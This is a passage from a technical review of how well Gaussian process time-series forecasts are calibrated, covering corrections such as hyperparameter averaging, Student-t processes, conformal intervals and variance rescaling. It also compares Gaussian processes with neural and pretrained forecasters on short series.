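The Gaussian process gave the best coverage and the most accurate forecasts. Baviera and Messuti call its intervals reliable based on a likelihood-ratio test of whether the coverage matches the stated probability. But they report that test only for the 99% interval, which about six days of the year fell outside. Applying the test to the 90% and 95% intervals gives statistics of about 7 and 10, against a threshold of 2.7, so those intervals were somewhat too narrow. The test is too strict, though, because it assumes that days are independent. The paper is also inconsistent. Its text puts 95.9% of days inside the 95% interval, with 15 outside, but its table implies 33 outside.

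Two features made forecasting a year ahead easier. Baviera and Messuti used the weather that actually occurred, so the forecasts include no error from predicting it, and a real forecast would need wider intervals. The dependence on the previous day also fades quickly. With independent daily shocks and a coefficient of 0.819, the variance reaches 98% of its limit after ten days, so the horizon barely affects it for the rest of the test year. From then on, the forecast depends mainly on the seasonal pattern and the weather, and two years of data show both.

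### Other evidence

Rawson, Ladopoulou and Dellaportas (2025), in *Multi-task Neural Diffusion Processes*, cite earlier work in which sparse Gaussian processes overstated their uncertainty on wind-turbine data. Sparse Gaussian processes summarise a large data set by a few points to save computation. The earlier work predicted a turbine's output from its present operating conditions, so it does not show how underconfidence changes with the forecast horizon.

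The clearest figure for a long horizon comes from autoregressive models. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) sets the width of each interval from the model's recent forecast errors rather than a stated variance. Averaged over its data sets, the 90% intervals contained 87.1% of outcomes 22 steps ahead. The paper attributes the shortfall to the model being wrong at long horizons, not to the number of past errors used.

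## How can a miscalibrated variance be corrected?

Some corrections use only the data in the window. Others compare past forecasts with their outcomes, but a short series allows few such comparisons. Corrections that need less data rely more on the analyst's prior assumptions.

### Averaging over hyperparameters

Maximising the marginal likelihood treats the best-fitting hyperparameters as certainly right. The alternative is to put a prior on them, weight each setting by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, and average the forecasts. If setting j gives a mean μ_j and a variance s_j², the averaged forecast has

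> mean = average of μ_j
>
> variance = average of s_j² + variance of μ_j

Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019) derive this formula in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*. It has the same form as the formula for uncertain inputs in step-by-step forecasting. The second term reflects how much the predicted signal varies across plausible settings.

For the forecast from the readings 0.5 and 1.0, length-scales of 1, 2, 4 and 100 fitted about equally well, and the best of them, ℓ = 4, gave a signal variance of 0.14. If the four have equal prior probability, their weights are between 0.21 and 0.27. The average variance is then 0.25 and the variance of the means is 0.01, for a total of 0.26. Averaging over the four length-scales nearly doubles the variance, but the result depends on the prior, and removing ℓ = 1 from it lowers the total to 0.16.

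The averaged forecast is a mixture of normal distributions, some narrow and some wide, so it has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance. In the example, the signal lies more than three standard deviations from the mean 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. The mixture's quantiles have no simple formula, so Lalchand and Rasmussen draw random values from it and take their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

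Lalchand and Rasmussen compared averaging over hyperparameters with using a single best fit on two series. They averaged using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws random hyperparameter settings in proportion to their weights. On airline passenger numbers, with 100 months to fit and 44 to forecast, averaging reduced the root-mean-square error from 21.1 to 16.5 and the average minus log score from 4.62 to 4.31. On carbon dioxide levels, the error fell from 4.23 to 2.37 and the score from 3.03 to 2.53. Several hyperparameters were so uncertain on the airline series that Lalchand and Rasmussen centred their priors on the maximum-likelihood estimates. This used the data twice, which tends to make the averaged intervals too narrow.

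Simpson, Lalchand and Rasmussen (2020), in *Marginalised Gaussian Processes with Nested Sampling*, ran a larger test on thirteen series of up to 1,000 readings, fitting the model to the first 60% of each. Their kernel was a spectral mixture with seven components and 22 hyperparameters. They also tried nested sampling, which keeps a set of hyperparameter settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one, so it can find separate peaks of the likelihood. The table gives the average minus log score, where lower is better.

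| Method | All 13 series | Without the wages series |
|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 18.7 | 7.0 |
| Averaging with HMC | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Averaging with nested sampling | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Most of the apparent gain comes from one series, on which the single fit scored 159, but averaging still helped on the rest. Nested sampling beat the single fit on 11 of the 13 series and HMC beat it on 9, but HMC did worse on the carbon dioxide series, scoring 3.32 against 1.50 for the single fit. With a squared exponential kernel, which has far fewer hyperparameters, nested sampling gained almost nothing outside the wages series.

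On a series of birth counts, nominal 95% intervals contained 84% of outcomes with the single fit, 93% with HMC and 99% with nested sampling, so averaging can also make intervals too wide. In simulations with only 10 training points, Simpson and colleagues found that maximum likelihood grossly underestimated the noise. Nested sampling scored better than maximum likelihood at every combination of sample size and noise level.

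Averaging covers only the settings of the chosen kernel. If no setting has the right smoothness or trend, the averaged variance can still be wrong.

### Student-t processes

The overall scale of the covariance is the easiest hyperparameter to average over, because the calculation has an exact answer. Suppose an unknown common factor multiplies both the signal and the noise variance, and the analyst gives it an inverse-gamma prior, the standard choice for an unknown variance. The values at any set of times then follow a joint Student t distribution, and the model is called a Student-t process. The forecast mean does not change. With C = K + σ_n² I, the variance is the usual one multiplied by

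> (ν − 2 + yᵀC⁻¹y) / (ν − 2 + n)

where ν > 2 sets the strength of the prior. The forecast has ν + n degrees of freedom, so its tails approach those of a normal distribution as the window grows.

The variance of a Student-t process, unlike that of an ordinary Gaussian process, depends on the observed values. Under the ordinary model, the signal variance was 0.27 both for the readings 0.5 and 1.0 and for the much less plausible readings 1.5 and −1.5. Under a Student-t process with ν = 5, it is 0.22 for the first pair and about 1.3 for the second. However, the Student-t process scales the variance by the same factor at every horizon, so it cannot correct a variance that grows at the wrong rate.

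### The scale from leave-one-out errors

The leave-one-out estimate of the scale is the average squared standardised error over the readings, and it can be computed without refitting. For noise-free readings, *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2013) gives the error for reading i as (K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii and its variance, before scaling, as 1/(K⁻¹)_ii.

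When the kernel is right, maximum likelihood estimates the scale more precisely than leave-one-out cross-validation. If the true scale is 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate has variance 2/n. Bachoc shows that the leave-one-out estimate's variance is at least that large and can be close to 2 however large n is. One reason is that neighbouring leave-one-out errors are correlated. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) shows that correcting for these correlations gives the maximum-likelihood estimate.

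Leave-one-out cross-validation can give better variances than maximum likelihood when the kernel is wrong, as it did in Bachoc's simulations with 70 points scattered over five dimensions. There, its predictive variances were closer to the actual errors once the kernel was clearly wrong. On a regular grid, which is how most time series are sampled, it did worse than maximum likelihood because it fitted the variance scale to gaps of one particular size.

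Leave-one-out can also be used to choose the length-scale, but *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) finds that for noise-free data this criterion, like maximum likelihood, is ill-posed, and its best length-scale can be infinite.

The main objection to rescaling forecast variances using held-out readings inside the window is that those readings have neighbours on both sides, while a forecast has them on only one. With an exponential kernel and noise-free readings 0.1ℓ apart, the error variance is 0.10σ_f² for a missing reading inside the window, 0.18σ_f² for the next reading and 0.86σ_f² ten steps ahead. If the kernel is right, the same scaling factor corrects all three variances. If it is wrong, a factor that fits well inside the window can make the forecasts worse.

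Suppose a Brownian motion kernel is fitted to fractional Brownian motion with H = 0.8, a signal whose movements tend to continue. The model predicts each left-out point as the average of its two neighbours. Because of this tendency, the error variance of the prediction is only 0.48 times the stated variance. The leave-one-out scale is therefore about half the maximum-likelihood scale, and it gives narrower intervals beyond the window.

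| Steps ahead | Coverage of 95% interval, maximum-likelihood scale | Coverage of 95% interval, leave-one-out scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 83% |
| 5 | 77% | 60% |
| 20 | 57% | 42% |

Naslidnyk and colleagues proved an advantage for leave-one-out that concerns errors between the readings, so their result does not contradict these figures. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) states that leave-one-out on a time series evaluates interpolation performance.

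### Rolling-origin validation

Rolling-origin validation tests a model only on forecasts of later readings. The analyst fits the model to the first L readings, forecasts h steps ahead, adds one reading and repeats until no outcomes remain to compare with the forecasts. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, call this leave-future-out cross-validation. They recommend it because leave-one-out lets later readings influence predictions of earlier ones, which makes a model look better than it is. The analyst can then choose the kernel or length-scale with the best total log score at the horizon that matters.

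A series of N readings gives N − L − h + 1 errors at horizon h, so 24 monthly readings with L = 12 give only one error twelve steps ahead. These forecasts also use shorter windows than the final forecast, so their errors tend to be larger.

Bürkner and colleagues reduce the computation by reweighting the hyperparameter draws from one fit for use in the next, and refit only when a diagnostic shows the weights have become unreliable. Fitting a short window is quick, so this matters mainly when the analyst averages over hyperparameters.

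### Rescaling the variance after fitting

Past errors can also correct the variance of a model that the analyst has already fitted. Let z_1 to z_m be the standardised errors of past forecasts. If every predicted standard deviation is wrong by the same factor s, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

> s = √( (z_1² + … + z_m²) / m )

*Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) derives this formula for neural networks, but the formula applies to any normally distributed forecast. The forecast mean stays the same.

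Suppose a series of 20 readings gives six one-step errors, with standardised values of 0.4, −1.9, 1.1, 2.3, −0.6 and 1.5. Their squares add up to 12.9, so the estimated correction factor is s = √(12.9/6) = 1.47, which means widening every interval by almost half. Six errors give only a rough estimate, though. If they are independent and normal, a 95% confidence interval for the true factor runs from 0.94 to 3.2, so the original intervals may have been right or only about a third of the correct width.

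The next table shows how the uncertainty in the estimated factor shrinks as more errors are used to estimate it. The last column is the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses the estimated factor as if it were exact.

| Independent past errors | True factor as a multiple of the estimate (95% range) | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 to 2.20 | 90% |
| 18 | 0.76 to 1.48 | 93% |
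| 50 | 0.84 to 1.24 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 95% |

The analyst can restore the coverage by taking the multiplier from a Student t distribution with m degrees of freedom. For six errors the multiplier is 2.45 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval in the example becomes the mean plus or minus 3.6 original standard deviations (2.45 × 1.47).

A single factor cannot correct every horizon, as the fractional Brownian motion example showed. With H = 0.8 and the maximum-likelihood scale, the standard deviation should be multiplied by 1 at one step, 1.6 at five steps and 2.5 at twenty. Pooling equal numbers of errors from the three horizons gives a factor of 1.8. The 95% intervals then contain almost every outcome at one step but only 85% at twenty. Average coverage over the three horizons is still 94%, close to the nominal level.

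Using a separate factor for each horizon avoids this problem but leaves few errors for estimating each factor. A compromise is to make the logarithm of the factor linear in the logarithm of the horizon, which requires estimating two parameters instead of one per horizon. This relationship is exact for fractional Brownian motion, but a single short series provides little evidence about whether it holds for other processes.

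### Conformal intervals from ranked errors

Conformal prediction builds prediction intervals without assuming normal errors. The simplest version, split conformal, computes |z| for m past forecasts that played no part in fitting the model. It sorts these scores to find a cut-off q, then sets the interval to the forecast mean plus or minus q predicted standard deviations. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) applies this method to Gaussian process predictions of atomic properties.

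The guarantee assumes that the m past scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent errors from one distribution. If there are no ties, the next score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the largest past score with probability 1/(m + 1). An interval that uses the largest past score as its cut-off therefore contains the outcome with probability m/(m + 1), and no smaller cut-off can guarantee more.

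- A 90% interval requires m/(m + 1) ≥ 0.90, so m must be at least 9.
- A 95% interval requires m/(m + 1) ≥ 0.95, so m must be at least 19.
- A 99% interval requires at least 99 past errors.

With fewer errors, only an infinitely wide interval carries the guarantee. The six errors in the example can support at most 86% coverage (6/7), with an interval of the mean plus or minus 2.3 standard deviations. If the errors may be skewed, an analyst can rank the positive and negative ones separately, but each end of the interval then needs enough errors. This raises the minimum to 19 errors for a 90% interval and 39 for a 95% interval.

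The interval can still be unstable with the minimum number of errors. With nine errors, the 90% interval depends entirely on the largest one. If the errors are normal, the cut-off falls between 1.1 and 2.8 in nine out of ten samples, against an ideal value of 1.64, and the true coverage then ranges from 72% to 99%. The guarantee applies only to the average coverage over many samples of past errors.

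### Calibration of interpolated values

Pion and Vazquez tested two corrections of this kind for noise-free interpolation, both based on standardised leave-one-out errors. CPS-GP ranks the errors to build a full conformal distribution for each prediction. BCR-GP keeps the forecast mean and fits to the errors a bell curve whose tails can be heavier or lighter than normal. It then chooses a cautious spread, larger than 90% or 99% of the values that remain plausible given the errors. For the six errors above, the 90% version gives a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.47, assuming a normal curve and a flat prior on the logarithm of the factor.

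They fitted each model to 20 points per input dimension and tested it at 4,000 other points. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 100 repetitions, using the 90% rule for BCR-GP.

| Test function | Points | Gaussian process | CPS-GP | BCR-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 40 | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| Branin | 40 | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Hartmann, 3 inputs | 60 | 95% | 94% | 96% |
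| Rosenbrock, 6 inputs | 120 | 91% | 93% | 94% |

Both methods corrected intervals that were too narrow and ones that were too wide. However, the correction can make intervals much wider. On the Goldstein–Price function, the 95% intervals of CPS-GP were on average 4.4 times as wide as the original ones. Jackknife+, another conformal method, reached the same 93% coverage with intervals 1.6 times as wide as the originals.

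With only five points per dimension, the 95% CPS-GP intervals had infinite average width. The conformal guarantee also requires the analyst to choose the hyperparameters without using the errors to be ranked. On a difficult function with six inputs, fitting the hyperparameters to the same data noticeably reduced coverage when there were few points. Setting aside half of 60 points for the fit raised the root-mean-square error from 0.30 to 1.03, so Pion and Vazquez reused the data and accepted approximate coverage.

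These results do not carry over directly to forecasting, because the test points came from the same region as the data, whereas a forecast is always for a time after the last reading. An analyst could apply either method to rolling-origin errors, but a short series provides far fewer of these than leave-one-out errors.

### Dependence and drift

The counting argument, by which the next error exceeds all nine past errors one time in ten, fails when the past errors are correlated. If forecasts are made ten steps ahead from origins one step apart, neighbouring errors under Brownian motion share nine of their ten shocks, so nine such errors contain little more information than one or two. The next forecast's error depends on entirely new shocks. If all nine past errors were copies of a single one, the next error would exceed them half the time.

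Drift breaks exchangeability too. In the earlier example of changing volatility, the error variance is three times as large in turbulent periods as in calm ones. A 90% interval built from calm errors contains only 66% of turbulent outcomes, and adding more calm errors doesn't fix this.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. For a target miss rate α, it uses a working rate α_t and updates it after each outcome:

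> α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss widens the next interval and each success narrows it slightly. Starting from α_1 = α = 0.1, the share of misses over T outcomes differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT) for any sequence of outcomes.

This guarantee applies to average coverage over the long run, not to any particular forecast. Intervals that are sometimes infinite and sometimes empty could satisfy it. It is also weak for short series. With γ = 0.05, the bound on the coverage error still exceeds 100% after 18 outcomes and falls to five percentage points only after 380. At horizon h, each correction also arrives h steps late.

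### Noise that changes with time

Another option is to model the changing volatility directly. The analyst replaces the single noise variance in K + σ_n² I with a different value for each reading and models the logarithm of these values with a second Gaussian process. The forecast intervals then widen after a volatile stretch and narrow after a calm one, and stay that way for as long as the volatility usually persists.

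This second process needs data to learn from. A variance estimated from m independent readings has a relative standard error of about √(2/m). Detecting a threefold difference in variance between a calm and a turbulent period at two standard errors therefore takes about 13 readings from each, even if the signal is known exactly. On a shorter series, a model with changing noise may fit chance variation as a change in volatility. A Student-t process is then safer because it adjusts only one overall scale.

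### One short series or many related ones

For a single series of 10 to 30 readings, the most useful correction is averaging over hyperparameters, combined with the priors and bounds already described and a Student t distribution for the scale. Rolling-origin errors are then mainly a check. If they are clearly larger than the model predicts, the analyst can widen the intervals by a single cautious factor, but a few small errors do not justify narrowing them. Conformal intervals become practical at one step ahead with several dozen past errors, and longer horizons need proportionally more.

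Separate factors for each horizon, conformal intervals for long horizons and models with changing noise all work better with many related series. If 200 comparable series each supply one error twelve steps ahead, the factor for that horizon has a standard error of about 5%, compared with 29% for six errors. The conformal argument requires the new series to be exchangeable with the others, which is often easier to defend than exchangeability over time. The coverage holds only on average across the collection, so it can be much lower for an unusually volatile series. The series should also come from different periods, since a recession can cause large errors in all of them at once.

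## How do Gaussian processes compare with neural network forecasters on small data?

Published comparisons between Gaussian processes and neural networks mix three situations. An analyst can train a network on a single short series, train one network on many related series and use it for all of them, or use a network that others have trained on a large, varied collection to forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separates these pretrained "foundation models" from earlier networks that learned across related series. The training data range from a few dozen readings to many millions, so a result from one situation is weak evidence about the others.

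### A network trained on one short series

The simplest neural forecaster is a multilayer perceptron. It feeds the last few values of the series to a layer of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes it through an S-shaped function. The forecast is a weighted sum of their outputs. With 5 inputs and 11 hidden units, the network has 78 weights, but thirty readings give only 25 training examples, each pairing five consecutive values with the next one.

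In linear regression, prediction error grows as the number of weights approaches the number of examples. If least squares estimates p weights from n independent examples with normally distributed inputs, the error variance on new data is on average 1 + p/(n − p − 1) times the variance with the true weights.

| Training examples | 3 weights | 10 weights | 78 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.14 | 1.71 | no unique fit |
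| 100 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

Real networks do better than the results in the last column because their designers stop training early or penalise large weights. Both measures amount to assumptions about the signal, but they are hard to translate into a length-scale or a noise level.

A Gaussian process can be as flexible as a neural network. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and independent random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. On short series, the Gaussian process differs because its kernel fixes in advance how strongly the fit penalizes each pattern, leaving only two or three numbers to estimate. A standard count of the effective parameters in the fit is the sum of the diagonal entries of K(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹. For the readings 0.5 and 1.0 with ℓ = 2, it is 1.5 out of a possible 2.

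### The M3 comparisons of 2010 and 2018

In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2010), Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues tested eight machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. They used 63 to 108 readings from each series for training and another 18 for testing, and made all forecasts one month ahead. Before fitting, they took logarithms, removed any seasonal pattern and scaled each series. The Gaussian process used a squared exponential kernel on up to five past values, with hyperparameters that maximised the marginal likelihood.

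In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) repeated the test on the same series and added two recurrent networks and eight statistical methods. Both studies measured the symmetric percentage error, which is the absolute error divided by the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

| Method | 2010, past values as inputs | 2010, moving averages as inputs | 2018 |
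|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.57% | 8.34% | 8.39% |
| Bayesian neural network | 10.27% | 8.58% | 8.17% |
| Gaussian process | 9.47% | 9.62% | 9.14% |
| Simple recurrent network | – | – | 9.48% |
| LSTM | – | – | 11.67% |
| Exponential smoothing | – | – | 7.12% |
| Random walk with seasonal adjustment | – | – | 8.58% |

In a 2010 comparison with past values as inputs, the perceptron ranked first and the Gaussian process second. The perceptron was the best method on 36% of the series and the Gaussian process on 16%. In a 2018 comparison, statistical methods beat every neural network, and the Gaussian process did worse than a random walk.

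The set-up probably explains much of the Gaussian process's poor performance. A squared exponential kernel on past values pulls the forecast back to the prior mean when the series leaves its training range, as a growing series does. Ahmed and colleagues did not remove trends, and the options for their perceptron included having no hidden units, which makes it a linear rule that continues a trend. Makridakis and colleagues removed trends, but they started the noise variance at 0.001, chose only the number of past values by validation, and do not report fitting the length-scale. Corani and colleagues used time as the input, a sum of kernels, and priors from other series, and their Gaussian process matched or beat exponential smoothing and ARIMA on M3 data.

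The 2018 study also shows the networks overfitting. The LSTM fitted the training readings more closely than exponential smoothing did, with a normalised squared error of 1.84 against 2.30, but its forecasts were much worse. Over 18 months, the better of the two networks that Makridakis and colleagues tested at longer horizons had an average error of 12.1%, against 10.9% for the best statistical method. They did not test the Gaussian process beyond one month, so neither study shows how its variance grows at longer horizons.

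*Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) tests whether the 2018 ranking holds only for short series. On 90 series from several fields, statistical methods forecast better when the training sample was small, and machine learning methods overtook them as it grew. A later review, *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, reports that machine learning has improved steadily from one forecasting competition to the next. It now leads on some kinds of series, such as those with high spectral entropy, whose variance is spread almost evenly over frequencies. By the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula, the past of such a series does little to improve any linear forecast, so the gain must come from nonlinear patterns or from information in other series. The review also notes that clear results on whole forecast distributions are still lacking.

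### Training on many related series

Pooling 500 series of 30 readings gives the network 12,500 training examples instead of 25, so estimating its 78 weights adds almost no error in the table above. But the network then has to infer from each window which kind of series it is forecasting.

Suppose each series is a first-order autoregression with unit variance, and the coefficient φ varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 from one series to another. Under an exponential kernel, this corresponds to length-scales between 1.4Δt and 9.5Δt. Uncertainty about φ adds roughly the variance of φ to the one-step error:

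- 20 readings of the new series, without the others: 0.026
- the other series, without the 20 readings: 0.013
- both together: 0.009

The collection is therefore as useful as about 38 readings of the new series. The gain is modest here compared with the unforecastable shocks, which have an average variance of about 0.5. It is larger for the variance at long horizons, which depends much more on φ.

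Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, prove that the best forecast of a network trained on many series is an average over all the processes that could have produced the window, weighted by how likely each one is. Even if the next value depends only on the last P values, the network generally needs a longer window, because that many values do not reveal which process produced them. They simulated 1,000 series from different nonlinear autoregressions with P = 2. Networks trained on one series each came close to the smallest possible error with a window of two values, so each series must have been long enough to train a network. A single network shared by all the series needed a far longer window. It did nearly as well with two recent values when it also received an older stretch of the same series.

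A Gaussian process can pool too. If all the series share one set of hyperparameters θ, the analyst maximises the sum of their log marginal likelihoods:

> log p(y_1, …, y_N | θ) = log p(y_1 | θ) + … + log p(y_N | θ)

With 500 series of 30 readings, each evaluation takes only about two million arithmetic operations. If the series differ, the analyst can instead estimate the distribution of the hyperparameters across the collection, as Corani and colleagues did, and use it as a prior. The likelihood of the new window then serves the same purpose as the weights in Butera and colleagues' average. If the series also move together, the kernel can include covariances between them, so that a reading from one series narrows the forecast of another.

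In the autoregressive example, a pooled Gaussian process and a pooled network would use the same information and produce nearly the same forecast. The network forecasts better when the series share a pattern that the chosen kernel cannot express, such as sudden spikes followed by slow recoveries, and there are enough series to learn that pattern from.

### Neural forecasters on data from known kernels

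Hankemeier and Schilling (2025), in *Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting*, trained 16 neural forecasters on data drawn from Gaussian processes with five kernels. The networks received 96 values and forecast the next 96 to 720. For each kernel, they generated four series of hourly values covering a year and used 70% of the values for training, so this is not a small-data test. It is useful because the covariance of every series is known.

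The table gives the mean squared error 96 steps ahead for four of the networks. CycleNet is given the cycle length, learns a repeating pattern and subtracts it. DLinear splits the window into a moving average and a remainder and applies a linear rule to each. RLinear rescales every window to mean 0 and variance 1, applies one linear rule and undoes the scaling. iTransformer is based on attention, which computes a weight for each input from the data.

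| Kernel | CycleNet | DLinear | RLinear | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Periodic | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Squared exponential × periodic | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Rational quadratic | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Squared exponential + periodic | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 1.84 |

The rational quadratic kernel mixes squared exponential kernels with many different length-scales. Plain linear rules did fairly well on the squared exponential and periodic data. Networks that separate a trend from a seasonal part had a clear advantage on the other three kernels, and their lead did not depend much on the horizon. Transformers, which are networks built on attention, mostly did worse, and Hankemeier and Schilling suspect that these models overfit small data sets.

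Since the data were standardised, always forecasting the mean would score about 1. On two kernels, even the best network did no better than that at 96 steps. In the same situation, the forecast of a Gaussian process with the right kernel would return to the mean without extra computation.

The errors above 1 may come from rescaling each window, as RLinear and many of the transformers do. Rescaling removes the window's level, so the network cannot forecast a return to a fixed long-run average. Subtracting the average of a short window similarly harmed long-range forecasts under an exponential kernel. On a real weather data set, whose level drifts, the order reversed, with errors of 0.08 for RLinear, 0.11 for DLinear and 0.14 for CycleNet. Choosing whether to rescale each window in a network is thus similar to choosing between a kernel without a fixed level and one with it.

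Hankemeier and Schilling did not include a Gaussian process among the forecasters, although one with the known kernel would give the smallest possible error. The networks seem to fall far short of that limit. With the published settings, the periodic signal repeats exactly every 24 hours and its noise variance is 10⁻¹⁰, so copying the value from the day before should be almost perfect, yet the best network scored 0.45. The data probably contained more noise, or used a different time scale, than the description implies, so the results are more useful for ranking the networks than for measuring how far they are from the smallest possible error.

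### How a network can imitate a Gaussian process

A network can also learn the forecast formulas. Samuel Müller and colleagues proposed such networks, called prior-data fitted networks, in 2022. The training program draws a process at random from a prior, generates a series from it, hides the end and scores the network's forecast of the hidden part. It repeats this for very many series and adjusts the weights to raise the average log score. Given the visible part of a series, the forecast with the highest expected log score is the distribution of continuations among simulated series that begin the same way, which is the Bayesian forecast under the prior.

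The example with two readings shows this on a small scale. If we simulate many sets of three noisy readings with ℓ = 2, σ_f² = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1, we can fit a linear rule that predicts the third from the other two. As the number of simulations grows, the rule's weights approach −0.26 and 1.01 and its error variance approaches 0.37. These are the values that the forecast formulas gave, so the fitted rule reproduces the Gaussian process forecast without inverting a matrix.

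If the simulation also draws the length-scale ℓ at random from 1, 2, 4 and 100, the best forecast is no longer linear in the readings, because the readings carry information about ℓ. The ideal network would then reproduce the average over hyperparameters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and nested sampling must compute this average anew for every series, whereas the network does the heavy computation once, during training.

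*Timestral* (2026), a report on Mistral's family of pretrained forecasters, interprets such models as approximate Bayesian forecasters whose training data act as the prior. Many of those data come from Gaussian processes. Chronos, an earlier pretrained forecaster, drew 10% of its training series from a Gaussian process generator, and another, TiRex, drew about a third from an extended version. Timestral trained first on synthetic series alone, then on a mixture of real and synthetic series. Most recent models predict quantiles instead of a full distribution, but the quantiles that minimize their expected training loss are those of the same Bayesian forecast.

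The approximation inherits the faults of its prior. According to *Timestral*, training series with too much unpredictable variation make the intervals too wide even for regular data, and series with too little make the model overconfident. An analyst can inspect and change a Gaussian process's prior, but with a pretrained network can change only the window.

### Pretrained forecasters on short windows

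On large benchmarks, pretrained networks are now the most accurate general-purpose forecasters. Among the models compared, the largest Timestral model, with 209 million parameters, ranks first on every reported measure in three such benchmarks. A forecast takes about a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor. But the scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they do not show how accurate the model is with only 20 or 30 readings. The model reads its input in blocks of 32 time steps, so a series of 30 readings would fit in a single block.

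Butera and colleagues compared two pretrained models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, with PatchTST, a network they trained only on series from the target field. They tested the models on traffic, energy use and climate series that were excluded from PatchTST's training. The pretrained models needed a much longer window to match PatchTST, even though their training data included all three fields.

The autoregressive example suggests why. A forecaster trained on series from one field learns that φ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A general-purpose forecaster that has to allow for any value between −1 and 1 needs about 37 more readings to estimate φ with the same certainty. A Gaussian process with a well-chosen prior starts with the same information as the specialised network, and so would a pretrained model if it could accept that information in some other form.

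A longer window could help a model identify the process behind the series, or it could include distant values that directly affect the next one. To separate these effects, Butera and colleagues gave the pretrained models the last 24 values plus an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most data sets, the error fell about as much as it did with a longer unbroken window, so the extra readings mainly helped the models identify the process. A forecaster with only one short series can't use this method because there are no older readings to add.

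### Calibration of pretrained forecasters

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five pretrained models with ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS on six data sets. It measured calibration error as the average gap between a stated probability, from 10% to 90%, and the share of outcomes below the corresponding quantile. The pretrained models' error was close to or below 0.05 on every data set except monthly patent counts, where all methods were overconfident. Their error stayed in that range even 64 steps ahead on several data sets, while ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger errors and were usually underconfident.

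One control used simulated data in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus a normal shock. Such data follow a Gaussian process with an exponential kernel and ℓ = 9.5Δt. The pretrained models forecast the data well and were better calibrated than ARIMA, even though the ARIMA family includes the true process. ARIMA is only a rough substitute for a correctly specified Gaussian process, because its fitting procedure also has to choose the number of terms.

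Adler and colleagues also replaced the output layer of each pretrained model. Versions that output a normal distribution were consistently underconfident and less well calibrated than versions that output quantiles, a Student t distribution or a mixture. Adler and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution is too inflexible. Heavy-tailed errors would produce this underconfidence. In the earlier example of Student t errors with three degrees of freedom, the normal distribution's 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, the levels at which the study measured underconfidence, contain 31%, 57%, 76% and 89% of outcomes.

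A Gaussian process also predicts normal distributions, so its intervals have the same problem of being too wide on heavy-tailed data. On a short series, uncertainty in its hyperparameters has the opposite effect and tends to make the intervals too narrow. The result for the normal output layers does not show which effect is larger. Switching to a Student-t process would help mainly while the window is short.

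Some pretrained models forecast one block of steps at a time and, as in the naive method, feed back only their own median or mean. In tests by Adler and colleagues, all the models that fed forecasts back were overconfident at long range, and more so when the blocks were short. Sampling whole trajectories worked better than feeding back a separate path for each quantile, and two models that forecast the full horizon in one pass tended to be even better calibrated.

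*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures the calibration of 14 pretrained models on 55 benchmark data sets, first with all forecast steps pooled and then separately at each step to expose the errors that pooling hides. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | All steps pooled | Average of the separate steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
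| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.158 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.154 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.165 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.194 |
| Sundial-Base | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 |

Some of the increase from left to right is sampling noise. With 50 independent test windows, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average error of about 0.05 at each step. But significance tests found significant differences between steps in 86% of the cases with at least 50 windows. Sundial is clearly miscalibrated even without such a test, since its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

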